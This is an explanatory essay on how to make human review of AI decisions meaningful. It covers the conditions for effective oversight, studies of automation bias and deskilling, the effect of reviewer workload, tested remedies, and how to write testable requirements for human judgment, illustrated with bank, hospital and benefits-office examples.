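The radiographer's scenario also raises the question of who is expert enough to review an AI's output. His hospital's AI marks a tumour on a scan that looks clear to him, and the tool may detect changes before a human eye can. One participant wrote that people should not use AI until they are experts, because "you need to be better than the AI" to know whether it is correct. By that standard, nobody could review this tool from the scan alone. The hospital team would need other evidence, such as a second scan a few weeks later. Radiographers might have known what evidence is realistic, and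 social workers could have said how long it takes to check a transcript.

### Forty speakers and no joint conclusion

In June and July 2024 the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, held four workshop sessions on human and organisational factors in managing AI risk. They wanted to find approaches that could go into guidance accompanying NIST's AI risk management framework. The first three sessions were online and covered participation, testing and organisational culture, and the last was an in-person review of the earlier ones. The University of Virginia's *Charting a safer path for AI* says that 40 people from universities, companies, civil society and government spoke.

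The series yielded themes and individual suggestions. Unlike the National Academies' consensus reports, in which a committee agrees on its findings, the proceedings, *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), present the opinions of individual participants and state that neither the other participants nor the planning committee endorse them. Press coverage easily blurs this difference. The University of Virginia, where one of the two co-chairs teaches, wrote of a consensus that existing evaluation tools are inadequate. TechTarget's *Humans in the loop won't prevent AI disasters, experts say* presented scepticism about human reviewers as an outcome of the series. Individual speakers may have held these views, but the format did not require all 40 to agree.

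Speakers in the workshop series disagreed about human control. *Designing Paths Forward* (2025), the National Academies' chapter on the last session, records that Marc Rotenberg of the Center for AI and Digital Policy wanted to prohibit systems that people cannot control after deployment. Ravi Parikh of the University of Pennsylvania answered that autonomous systems can bring significant benefits if experts help to design them for their purpose. A team that cites the series for either position is relying on one speaker's view.

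Several speakers discussed how to keep participation from becoming a formality. Mona Sloane, a co-chair, had warned with three colleagues in 2020 against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look legitimate. At the 2024 session, Nathanael Fast noted that power can determine whose feedback an organisation considers. Sheena Erete called for fair pay and lasting relationships with communities, and Tamara Kneese warned against wearing out the same few community experts. Kneese also pointed out that a slower release leaves time to use the feedback before anyone is harmed.

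Alexandra Givens proposed that organisations publish what they learned from participants and what they changed as a result. The bank's analyst could publish a list of every point from her workshop, stating whether the bank accepted it, why, and who decided. The shop owners could then see which points the bank had rejected, even if it rejected all of them.

Affected people have sometimes already said what they need, in places where designers don't look. Erie Meyer of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American regulator, explained how its staff used a public database of complaints to study chatbots in finance. Many customers had not used the word "chatbot", so the staff searched for "human" instead and found people complaining that they could not talk to one. The bank's analyst can search her own bank's complaints the same way and learn from customers who would never come to a workshop.

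### Testing what a workshop agrees on

If the loan officers and shop owners agree that a reviewer needs to see monthly sales, the analyst has good grounds for putting the figures on the screen. People who know the work from different sides have considered the idea and found no objection, and it is easy to try. Their agreement is also direct evidence of what people will accept, provided that those who have to accept it took part in the workshop. For example, shop owners can tell the bank which reasons for a refusal they would consider fair.

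Their agreement is no evidence that officers will look at the figures when they are busy, or make better decisions if they do. The analyst has to watch officers use a working version on ordinary files to find out what they do, since even people who know their instructions may fall back into old habits. She needs an experiment to find out whether their decisions improve.

One of the British judges proposed such an experiment. It would give AI assistance to a random half of the judges and compare how often their decisions went to appeal. Someone objected that it would take 500 years to collect enough data, but this depends on the court. If p₁ and p₂ are the shares of decisions that go to appeal without and with AI, each half needs roughly

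n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

decisions for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If AI reduced appeals from 5% to 4%, that would be about 6,700 decisions in each half, and more in practice because one judge's decisions resemble each other. A busy lower court could reach this number, but the Supreme Court could not. Appeals are also a rough measure of quality, since a litigant without money may have to accept a bad decision.

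The bank can get an answer sooner by giving officers applications from several years ago and showing the AI's rating to half the officers, chosen at random. It can then count how many bad loans each group would approve and how many good ones it would refuse. The test can cover only applications the bank accepted, because it does not know what became of the others. The officers will also know that it is a test and may decide differently. Tara Behrend, a psychologist, told the National Academies series about students in AI-based surgical training who avoided mistakes in a simulation. According to the University of Virginia, they did so because they feared the system would record their errors, not because they had learned more. The bank should therefore keep checking a sample of real decisions after the screen goes into use.

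## Conditions under which a reviewer still exercises judgment

Even if the bank's review screen did well in its experiment, the loan officers who now use it every day may stop judging applications. One officer might find that her manager reverses every loan she approves against the model's advice. Another might have 90 seconds per file. A third might no longer open the accounts because the model is nearly always right. Each problem has a different fix, so the bank has to know what a reviewer needs in order to judge.

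### Power, knowledge, self-control and intentions

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines four conditions that later research often builds on. It treats reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and argues that a person does this effectively if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

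Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. An officer who reads a file carefully, sees that the model misread the accounts and clicks "approve" lacks only causal power if the software treats her click as a comment and sends the refusal anyway. Sterz and colleagues call such choices "pseudo-options" and give the example of a broken stop button. An unattractive option still counts, so a worker who can halt a whole production line has causal power even if she would hate to use it.

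Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation to decide, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what an intervention would achieve. Even an alert, well-meaning officer with full authority lacks it if her screen shows that a bakery's sales are falling but not that the city had closed its street.

Someone has self-control if she can decide on any available course of action and follow through. Sterz and colleagues describe a person overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles whose job is so uneventful that her mind inevitably wanders. She may know how the vehicles work, have a working stop button and want to prevent accidents, but still not be paying attention when one is about to happen. Lack of sleep can have the same effect. A person can react quickly and still have self-control, as when a worker hits the stop button by reflex because a robot is about to injure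 a colleague.

A reviewer has fitting intentions when she intends to do what her role calls for. A racist reviewer of an admissions system may understand it perfectly and have full power to correct it, but use that power to reject the people of colour it ranked highly. More often, a reviewer probably lacks fitting intentions because she can't be bothered to do the job.

According to Sterz and colleagues, anyone with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the result. They therefore summarize effective oversight as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If they are right, a bank that gives its officers too little time to read the files cannot fairly place all the moral blame for bad decisions on those officers. They point out that the law may define responsibility differently.

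The definition is deliberately vague about how much is enough. A reviewer has sufficient knowledge if she knows enough to achieve her objectives, so the bank can't tell from the definition alone whether its officers know enough. The four conditions also describe oversight in general, which need not involve judging anyone's case. To meet a judgment requirement, the officer must have power over the decision on the individual applicant and know that applicant's case.

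### What the Dagstuhl framework adds

Researchers in computer science, psychology, philosophy and law discussed human oversight at a seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, Germany, from 29 June to 4 July 2025. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the seminar's report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, repeats the four conditions. But in the summary of one talk, Langer and Sterz list only three, with a single condition of "control and power", so the boundaries between the conditions are partly a matter of convenience.

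The framework from the seminar, which Gaube and colleagues published in March 2026, separates a task from its oversight and divides oversight into three layers. In a hospital, a radiologist corrects the AI's report on one patient in real time. A system designer looks at results across many patients and retrains the AI if it is getting worse. A compliance officer enforces regulations and contracts. One person can have several roles, and a radiologist who notices a pattern she can't fix can pass it on to someone who can. These layers are useful for oversight, but only the radiologist judges the individual patient's case, so the other two can't satisfy a judgment requirement on her behalf.

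Gaube and colleagues also break the conditions down into questions that help locate a fault. For knowledge, they ask whether the relevant information is available and whether the reviewer notices it and interprets it correctly. At the bank, monthly sales may be missing from the file, or the officer may overlook them on a third tab, or she may see them but not know what a seasonal business looks like. For intervention, they ask whether the reviewer has the authority, skill and willingness to act, and whether acting is feasible in the circumstances. An officer may be free to overrule the model but have to spend 40 minutes on paperwork each time.

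Monitoring can be treated as signal detection, in which a reviewer gathers clues until she has enough evidence to intervene. This helps explain why a reliable system is hard to review. Suppose the model is wrong on 1% of files, and a bank officer catches 80% of its errors but also objects to 5% of its correct answers. In 10,000 files she makes 80 justified objections and 495 unjustified ones, so only about one objection in seven is right. If the bank tells her how her objections turned out, she may well learn to stop making them, especially as the model improves and a smaller share of them are right.

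The framework comes with a template for documenting tasks, overseers and interventions. Gaube and colleagues filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, this showed that two designated overseers might each leave the work to the other. Gaube and colleagues didn't compare oversight designed with and without the template. *AI CHAOS!* (Khadar, Cecil and colleagues, 2026), the proposal for a follow-up workshop held that April, still cites a lack of well-defined methods for putting oversight into practice.

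### Reviewers who see the machine's answer

Automation bias can cause a reviewer to lose epistemic access even when every relevant fact is on her screen, because she stops looking for them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. The researchers randomly assigned half to receive error-free advice from ChatGPT-4o and half to receive advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Consulting the advice was optional, and about 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

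Graders who didn't know which group a physician was in scored the physicians' reasoning. Physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if scores in the other half were unaffected, the loss in the cases with errors was about 28 points.

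This doesn't prove that the advice misled anyone. Both groups had advice, so the physicians given flawed advice may have done worse partly because they got less help. A comparison with unaided physicians would separate the two effects. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals that included such a baseline. Correct advice improved their chances (presumably the odds) of a right decision tenfold, while wrong advice reduced their accuracy significantly below the baseline. The review adds that people defer more when the AI's answer is harder to check independently, which is also when a second opinion would be most useful.

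Experience partly protects reviewers from automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, another review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 simulation with 20 trainee radiologists, those at the higher level of training had about a tenth the odds of automation bias of those at the lower level. The size of that effect is uncertain because the sample was so small, and the trainees read written descriptions instead of images.

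These experiments contain far more errors than a hospital would tolerate from a real product, and the participants knew that no patient would be harmed. It is hard to guess which way this biases the results, because frequent errors may make people more careful while low stakes may make them careless. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) points out that most randomised studies of diagnostic support use fixed written cases or structured tasks. In its simulation, physicians received suggestions while they were still questioning the patient, and the researchers also saw signs of overreliance.

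### Reviewers who know that the advice is biased

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a much larger experiment, with a different result, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). First, 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany acted as applicants. They added up numbers for five minutes, which stood for work, and played a game in which they chose how much of a loan to repay. The researchers then trained models to predict who would do well. The "fair" models ignored gender and nationality, while the "generic" models used both and favoured men and Germans.

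In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned them to decide alone, with a fair model, or with a generic model. They told the people using the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the generic model as readily as the fair one, but neither closely. Even when a model rated one applicant two grades higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Without AI, they had slightly favoured women. The fair model removed this preference, while the generic model turned it into a preference for men and also made them less likely to choose Italians.

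Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they found "algorithm aversion", a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Their conclusion fits the 55% figure. But biased advice still changed who got the job or the loan, so reviewers who ignore a machine most of the time can still pass on its bias.

These professionals had the power to choose anyone, and they knew that the model could discriminate. Of the four conditions, they most likely fell short on intention, which the experiment itself had shaped. The researchers paid recruiters according to how many sums the chosen applicant had solved and bankers according to how much the applicant repaid, but paid no one for being fair. In later interviews and small workshops with 13 of the participants, people said they represented their employer's point of view and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines.

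The set-up was artificial. Participants knew only six things about each applicant, such as an age bracket and an interview score, which left them little to judge. When interviewed, participants said their value lay in assessing an applicant's specific situation and "soft" qualities, which the experiment gave them no chance to do.

Sterz and colleagues describe a related conflict of roles. A manager who must invite the best candidates and also prevent unfairness may be able to correct an unfair shortlist only by inviting people who look less suitable. A designer can't resolve this conflict by changing the interface. Faas and colleagues suggest that motivating and satisfying work makes fitting intentions more likely, but concede that designers may not be able to prevent ineffective oversight by someone with ill intentions or conflicting interests.

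### Time and volume

Too little time can undermine more than one condition. A reviewer with a few seconds per warning can't find out what it means, and if she has only a split second to override an output, she has no real power over it. In an editorial on clinical AI quoted in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, Khera and colleagues similarly expected the usual time pressure on clinicians to compound the errors that automation bias causes.

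AI can create this pressure by producing more work to review. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported on 802 developers who were producing twice as much code for review as before. Unless their employers also doubled the hours for reviewing, each piece of code now gets half as much attention, or half of it gets none. The output count doesn't show which of these happened or whether the reviews got worse, but an employer can infer from it that last year's review hours no longer allow the same scrutiny.

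AI agents divide a reviewer's work into many small requests. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its coding agent approved 93% of its permission requests, and gave this as a reason for letting software screen many of them. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so a careful user could have approved as many. But someone who finds a reason to refuse only one request in fourteen has little incentive to read them all closely. Accurate screening would help by letting the user concentrate on the doubtful requests. With any such screening, though, nobody judges the requests the software lets through.

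A bank that wants to plan the load can't simply divide the files by the officers. In a standard model of queues, with random arrivals and review times that vary, the average number of files waiting or under review is

ρ / (1 − ρ)

where ρ is the share of an officer's capacity in use. At 90% of capacity she has 9 files on average, and at 98% she has 49. She will feel pressure to hurry long before the bank assigns her more than she can do, so it has to leave some of her time free. Organisations often do the opposite. Gaube and colleagues cite productivity targets that reward reviewers for accepting AI outputs quickly, much as Cigna's monthly scorecards did.

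### Losing the skill to review

A reviewer needs enough skill to notice that something is wrong, and may lose that skill by relying on AI to find problems. Budzyń and colleagues looked for this deskilling in a 2025 study of four Polish clinics that had started using AI to find adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after. The detection rate therefore fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), or about a fifth.

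Lost skill is only one possible explanation. The study was observational, and the patients who had a colonoscopy without AI in the later period may have differed from earlier ones. Venet Osmani, who studies clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, pointed out that colonoscopies nearly doubled after the AI arrived, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired. Even when doctors used AI, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less often than they had unaided before it arrived. In randomised trials AI usually raises detection, so something besides lost skill probably changed at these clinics. Three months is also a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill, though perhaps long enough to lose the habit of searching as hard.

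Reviewers may not notice that they are losing their skills. In 2023 Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described an accounting firm where staff had relied on software for part of their work for years. Their skills had eroded, but neither they nor their managers acknowledged it. This was a single case, but it suggests that an employer can't just ask reviewers whether they could still do the work unaided.

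In a widely reported survey, researchers at Microsoft and Carnegie Mellon University asked 319 people who used generative AI at work at least weekly about their critical thinking, and collected 936 examples of tasks. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. The survey is weaker evidence on this point than its reputation suggests, because it relies on self-reports from a single moment and can't show that AI weakened anyone's thinking. Someone may also be right to think less about a task that the AI does well. At most, the survey suggests that problems may be found among reviewers who trust the system more than they trust themselves.

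In a bank with many junior officers, skills that people never acquire may be a more serious problem than skills they lose. A senior officer learned to recognise a struggling business by reading thousands of accounts. Someone who has only ever checked the model's summaries never developed that skill, so measuring a decline in her performance won't show that she lacks it.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

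The obvious remedy for automation bias is to make the reviewer record her own answer before she sees the machine's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this in 2021, along with two other designs: a delay before the AI's suggestion appeared, and a button people had to press to see it. Their 199 online participants had to find substitutes for ingredients in meals. When the AI was wrong, people followed it less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations. However, they least liked the designs that helped most, so a team that tests only whether users like a screen would probably choose the wrong one. People who generally enjoy thinking hard also benefited more than others.

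In 2022, Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI assistance. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first therefore makes the final answer more the reviewer's own, but it can also make her stubborn. A hospital that requires human judgment to improve accuracy has to weigh the errors avoided against the good advice rejected. It may accept some loss of accuracy if its aim is to keep authority with the reviewer.

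Recording the reviewer's answer before she sees the model's also takes more time. Suppose an officer needs 12 minutes to assess a file herself and 3 minutes to check the model's assessment. Recording her answer first on every file would take four times as long as only checking the model's. If she does so on a random fifth of the files, the average is 4.8 minutes, and the bank can still measure how often she independently agrees with the model. That would be a good way to keep up her skills and monitor the system, but it wouldn't satisfy a requirement that she judge every applicant, since she would only check the model's work on the other four-fifths.

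A newer remedy is to warn reviewers when the AI's advice may be wrong. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, 72 AI-trained physicians worked through six written cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was deliberately wrong in three. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three language models of different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

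The interval is wide, and the trial can't separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The average score also can't show whether physicians used their judgment. A physician who re-examines the case because the light is red is using hers, while one who drops the diagnosis because the light is red is only deferring to a different machine, and both would raise the score. A follow-up trial could distinguish them by including cases where all three models make the same mistake and the light is green, and recording who still catches the error.

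Explanations of the AI's reasoning have a poor record as a safeguard. In a 2023 study of 457 clinicians that AuntMinnieEurope describes, deliberately biased AI lowered diagnostic accuracy from 73% to 61.7%. Accuracy was 63.9% when the AI also gave explanations, a difference small enough to be due to chance. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. An explanation can still help a reviewer who already knows the case well enough to see that the explanation doesn't fit it.

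The evidence for training is more mixed. Sterz and colleagues cite evidence that people get better at spotting a system's errors after practising on examples of them. Physicians who took the 20-hour course in Pakistan were still misled by bad advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat. HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports on a University of Washington experiment in which people chose three of five applicants to interview, with simulated AI advice that was neutral or racially biased. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test of their own unconscious associations. Such a test is easy to add, but most of the bias remained, and a single laboratory session can't show whether the effect would last on the job.

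In another approach, called "conformal prediction", the machine presents a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen minimum probability, say 95%. If the set has only one answer, the machine decides. Otherwise, a person picks from the set. Sterz and colleagues cite a study in which restricting people to the set made the joint decisions more accurate on certain tasks. But the 95% is an average over many cases, and unusual cases may be the ones where the right answer is missing. A reviewer who is there to handle those cases needs a way to choose an answer outside the set.

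### What the designer can secure and what the employer must supply

At the bank, the software's designer and the employer each control part of what a loan officer needs.

| Condition | What the designer can build | What the employer must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | A decision that takes effect when the officer makes it | Managers who let it stand |
| Epistemic access | The full file, and a place to record her own answer before the model's rating appears | Time to read, news of how past loans turned out, and practice without the model |
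| Self-control | Fewer pointless alerts, and a limit on how many files arrive in an hour | Breaks, reasonable shifts and enough staff |
| Fitting intentions | Work in which her contribution makes a visible difference | Goals and pay that don't reward quick agreement |

The designer has most influence over the reviewer's epistemic access and almost none over the reviewer's intentions. Even a sound technical feature can fail because of how the employer uses it. Sterz and colleagues note that having to explain a decision can make reviewers more attentive. But if a bank demands a report only when an officer overrules the model, the officer may agree with the model to avoid writing one. The designer can ask for a short reason whether the officer agrees or disagrees. But if a manager then criticises only the officers who disagreed, officers will soon learn to give reasons for agreeing.

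The employer also has to define the officers' role. The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study asked for guidance on when to override AI and feedback on whether decisions had turned out well. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends both, as well as showing decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. Such data could show an officer at the bank that she overrules the model mostly in favour of applicants from her own town. She may have good reasons, since she knows the town, or she may not have noticed the pattern.

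A provider that sells the software to many banks can't set their staffing levels. It can state how many files an hour the screen was designed for and how much training it assumed in its tests, and it can make the software record when a bank exceeds that hourly rate. A bank whose officers don't have enough time would do better to send them fewer decisions than to have them give each decision less attention.

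## Writing and testing a requirement for human judgment

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a city pays housing benefit to people who live alone and earn less than $1,500 a month. It buys software that pays the claims it finds eligible and proposes to refuse the rest. The managers agree that a person should judge the proposed refusals, and their first draft of the requirement reads: "Where possible, qualified staff should adequately review refusals." This is too vague for a developer to build from or for a tester to identify a breach.

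### The marks of a good requirement

ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), the international standard that engineers usually cite by its number, 29148, sets out nine marks of a good requirement. INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023), from a professional body for systems engineers, defines the same nine and adds 42 rules for wording. In brief, a requirement should be:

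- necessary, so that dropping it would leave a need unmet
- appropriate, with the amount of detail that suits its level, such as a whole office or one screen
- unambiguous, with one possible reading for everyone who uses it
- complete, with every condition the reader needs
- singular, covering one thing
- feasible within the budget, the law and the available technology
- verifiable, so that someone can show whether the finished system meets it
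- correct, as an accurate version of the need behind it
- conforming to the project's standard pattern.

The managers' draft fails most of these. "Adequate" is on INCOSE's list of vague words to avoid, along with "appropriate", "sufficient", "effective" and "reasonable". "Where possible" is on its list of escape clauses. Laws on human oversight use several of these words, so a team that copies a legal clause into its specification usually gets a requirement it can't test. INCOSE also wants the responsible party to be the subject of an active sentence. This matters a great deal for judgment because "refusals shall be reviewed" leaves out the reviewer.

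A well-worded requirement can still be wrong. "The system shall record one click from a caseworker for each refusal" is clear, singular, cheap to build and easy to test, but it isn't correct, because nobody wanted a click. The team has to go back to the reason for involving a person to see that.

### From a value to a requirement

In 2013 the Dutch philosopher Ibo van de Poel described a hierarchy with values at the top, norms in the middle and design requirements at the bottom. One of his examples is housing for laying hens. The value is animal welfare, one norm is that hens should have enough living space, and a requirement sets a minimum floor area for each hen. Designers reach requirements by making values and then norms more specific, and anyone who doubts a requirement can ask which norm and value it serves.

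For the benefits office, the value might be fair treatment. A norm serving that value is that nobody should lose benefits because of circumstances the rule's authors did not foresee, unless a person has considered those circumstances. One requirement under that norm is that the reviewer sees the claimant's own statement. Requiring only a click fails when the team works upwards from the requirement to the norm, because a person can click without considering anything.

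Each step down the hierarchy is a choice rather than a deduction. One team might decide that considering someone's circumstances means reading her file, while another might require a phone call. So the team should write down who made each choice and why. The hierarchy also doesn't determine which values the office should start with, or what it should do when fairness to one claimant means a longer wait for the next.

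IEEE 7000, a 2021 standard, organises that earlier work. A team first describes how the system will operate and whom it will affect. It then asks those people about the harms and benefits they expect, the effects on people's character, and the duties at stake. It ranks the resulting values, turns them into "ethical value requirements", and derives system requirements from these by considering what could threaten each value. For example, if claimants say they fear that nobody will listen, the office might derive the requirement about their statements this way. The team also keeps a record that outsiders can follow. Because IEEE 7000 is a standard for a process, an office can follow every step and still write a poor requirement.

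Mao, Keung and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Requirements Engineering for GenAI-Enabled Software*, start from a different place. They look for "responsibility gaps", where someone is responsible for an outcome but lacks the control or understanding to answer for it. Their example is a law firm whose AI assistant flags risky clauses in contracts and suggests revisions. A paralegal checks the suggestions, and a senior lawyer oversees the process. The method has four steps:

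1. The analyst rates how often people can intervene in the system and how much of its reasoning they can see. The assistant scores low on both, a pattern that Mao and colleagues call "autonomous generation". The analyst can add other factors, such as the high sensitivity of contracts.
2. She classifies each person's role by authority and by type of involvement. The paralegal is a "reviewer" and the senior lawyer a "coordinator".
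3. She pairs the system with each role. A ready-made table of four system patterns and five roles names a typical gap for each of the 20 pairs. The paralegal has an "accountability gap", because she must approve suggestions that she can't trace to evidence. The lawyer has an "ownership gap", because several people share responsibility and nobody clearly takes it.
4. She turns each gap into a goal, assigns the goal to a person or to the system, asks what could prevent it, and writes requirements that remove the obstacle.

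For the law firm, this produces four requirements. The assistant must show sources, confidence indicators and short reasons for each suggestion. The paralegal must verify that each change has adequate evidence. The assistant must keep detailed logs. The senior lawyer must audit those logs periodically.

Each of these requirements specifies who does what, which clearly improves on "keep a human in the loop". But "adequate" and "periodic" are too vague to test, and none of the requirements gives the paralegal time to verify anything. Mao and colleagues let an analyst include workload in a role's description, but they left that field empty in their example. Auditing logs also doesn't settle who is responsible for a bad contract, so the ownership gap remains.

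Twenty-four people, 17 of them students, tested the method by writing requirements for two medical documentation systems. Each person used an ordinary goal-based method for one system and added the gap analysis for the other. Two experts who didn't know which method had produced which document then rated the results out of 5. With the gap analysis, consistency rose from 3.67 to 4.46, and the clarity of the links between gaps and requirements rose by the same amount. Completeness barely changed, at 3.67 compared with 3.63. The description of the sessions suggests that everyone used the ordinary method first, so practice may explain part of the gain. The experts also didn't rate whether a tester could verify the requirements, which is the most important criterion here.

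### What recent proposals fix

Other proposals skip the derivation and state directly what must be true of a system. They differ in how much they pin down.

Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, build on two conditions that the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out in 2018. Under the "tracking" condition, a system's behaviour must change with the relevant human reasons, as the mercury in a thermometer responds to temperature and ignores humidity. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must properly understand both what it can do and its moral significance. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues derive four properties from these conditions:

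- The system has explicit limits on where it may operate, on moral as well as technical grounds.
- The people and the AI have compatible pictures of the task, of each other's abilities and of who is in charge.
- Nobody has more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability.
- Anyone can trace what the AI did to decisions by people who knew they were responsible for them.

The property about responsibility, authority and ability is the most useful for a judgment requirement, because ability includes time and tools. A hiring manager who has the final say but merely signs off the AI's recommendations has authority she can't properly use. The moral limits are harder to build, and Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that these limits will stay blurred because people disagree about them. The researchers arrived at the properties by discussion among themselves and illustrate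 them with automated cars and hiring, so an engineer would still have to turn them into requirements.

Liu (2026) proposes LERA, an architecture in which a system can't act until someone or something has judged that it should, whereas most automated systems act unless somebody stops them. One layer forms the judgment, and a separate gate opens only on a signal from that layer. Every route to action runs through the gate, so neither an urgent deadline nor a more capable model can bypass it. Liu deliberately doesn't specify what the judgment must contain or how good it must be.

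A gate of this kind would stop software from sending refusals on its own. It would not have stopped Cigna, because a doctor's signature would pass the gate whether or not the doctor had exercised judgment. Liu writes that the system can't fill the judging role itself, but also lets the judgment layer combine human judgment with rules and algorithmic analysis, so it is unclear how much a person has to contribute. A claimant receives no money while the gate blocks her case, so for her the wait has the same effect as a refusal.

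In *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, Tan (2026) classifies each unit of work in an engineering project by how AI may take part in it. In some units, AI output can be accepted if it passes a fixed check or a statistically calibrated test. A unit is "Type C" if computation can't settle the matter, or if law or professional duty requires a named person. Nothing leaves a Type C unit without a recorded act by an identified person with the authority to release it. The AI may advise her on the decision or write a draft that she accepts. The record must show her authority, what the AI contributed, her reasons and the evidence she consulted. Until these arrangements exist, the unit is "not ready" and AI may not be used in it.

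Tan applied the scheme to the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, which he divided into 17 units. An AI wrote the program that defines the part's shape, and its output passed all 23 automatic checks. The calculated stresses also looked favourable. But engineers calculate stress on a mesh of small pieces and must show that the result stops changing as the pieces get smaller. The evidence for this fell short of a standard fixed in advance, so the stress results went to an engineer for judgment. This occasion for judgment is well specified because applying the rule shows which cases it can't settle.

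However, Tan writes that "human authority does not imply human correctness", and claims to guarantee only that an authorised person released the result. That person may be wrong, and the AI's advice may have made a mistake more likely.

*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (Prégent and Grinbaum, 2026) offers a training framework with 119 measures for putting ethical principles into practice. The two under the heading "Preserving human judgment" are that the interface should discourage automatic or hasty reactions, such as default approvals, and that the system should not penalise users for rejecting, ignoring or questioning its suggestions. Other measures include an organisational policy on which sensitive decisions must involve human judgment, and a system that enforces human participation at high-impact decision points.

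One training exercise illustrates the need for such measures with a fictional hospital system that drafts a report on any chest X-ray it rates as normal with confidence above 0.95. The radiologist sees only the draft and the confidence score, with no marked regions of the image, and can accept the draft with one click. A team could make "discourage" testable by requiring that the accept button works only after the radiologist has opened the image and recorded a finding. It could also require that rejecting a draft takes no more clicks than accepting it. The framework classes the "discourage" measure as technical, but a manager who counts rejections can penalise radiologists without changing the software. Prégent and Grinbaum present their measures as prompts for discussion rather than finished requirements. They ran eleven pilot training sessions but did not measure what participants learned.

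| Proposal | When a person judges | Who judges | What they know | Time | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues | When the system nears its moral limits | People whose ability and authority match their responsibility | A picture of the task compatible with the AI's | Part of "ability", no amount | To overrule and correct |
| Liu | Before every action | Partly open | Open | Open | Nothing happens without the judgment |
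| Tan | Where computation can't or may not decide | An identified, authorised person | She records the evidence consulted | Open | Nothing leaves without her act |
| Prégent and Grinbaum | At high-impact points the organisation defines | People with defined oversight duties | Confidence scores and guidance on when to doubt | No haste, no amount | To reject without penalty |

None of the four specifies how many minutes a reviewer should have. They could hardly set a time for every kind of work, but an office that adopts one of them without adding a number can still overload its reviewers.

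### Can anyone specify judgment without turning it into a rule?

A serious objection to specifying human judgment as a requirement is that such a requirement seems to be either a rule or impossible to test. If it specifies when a refusal is right, the reviewer only has to apply it, and software could do the same. Otherwise, a tester can't tell whether she judged well.

Jury trials suggest how to require human judgment without dictating the decision. The law determines which cases go to a jury, who may serve on it, what evidence the jurors hear, and that nobody may punish them for their verdict, but it leaves the verdict to them. Anyone can check whether a court followed these rules without having a view on whether the defendant is guilty. A design team can likewise specify when judgment is required, who exercises it, and what information, time and power that person needs, while leaving the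 decision to her. These are largely the conditions that research on human oversight has identified, stated in a form that someone can check.

This answer has limits. The conditions of a review can determine the content of the reviewer's judgment without anyone noticing, as when a screen makes her pick one of five reasons for refusal. A text box gives her more freedom. A reviewer may also have everything she needs and still not pay attention. Testers can check for inattention by planting errors, but only in cases that have a known answer.

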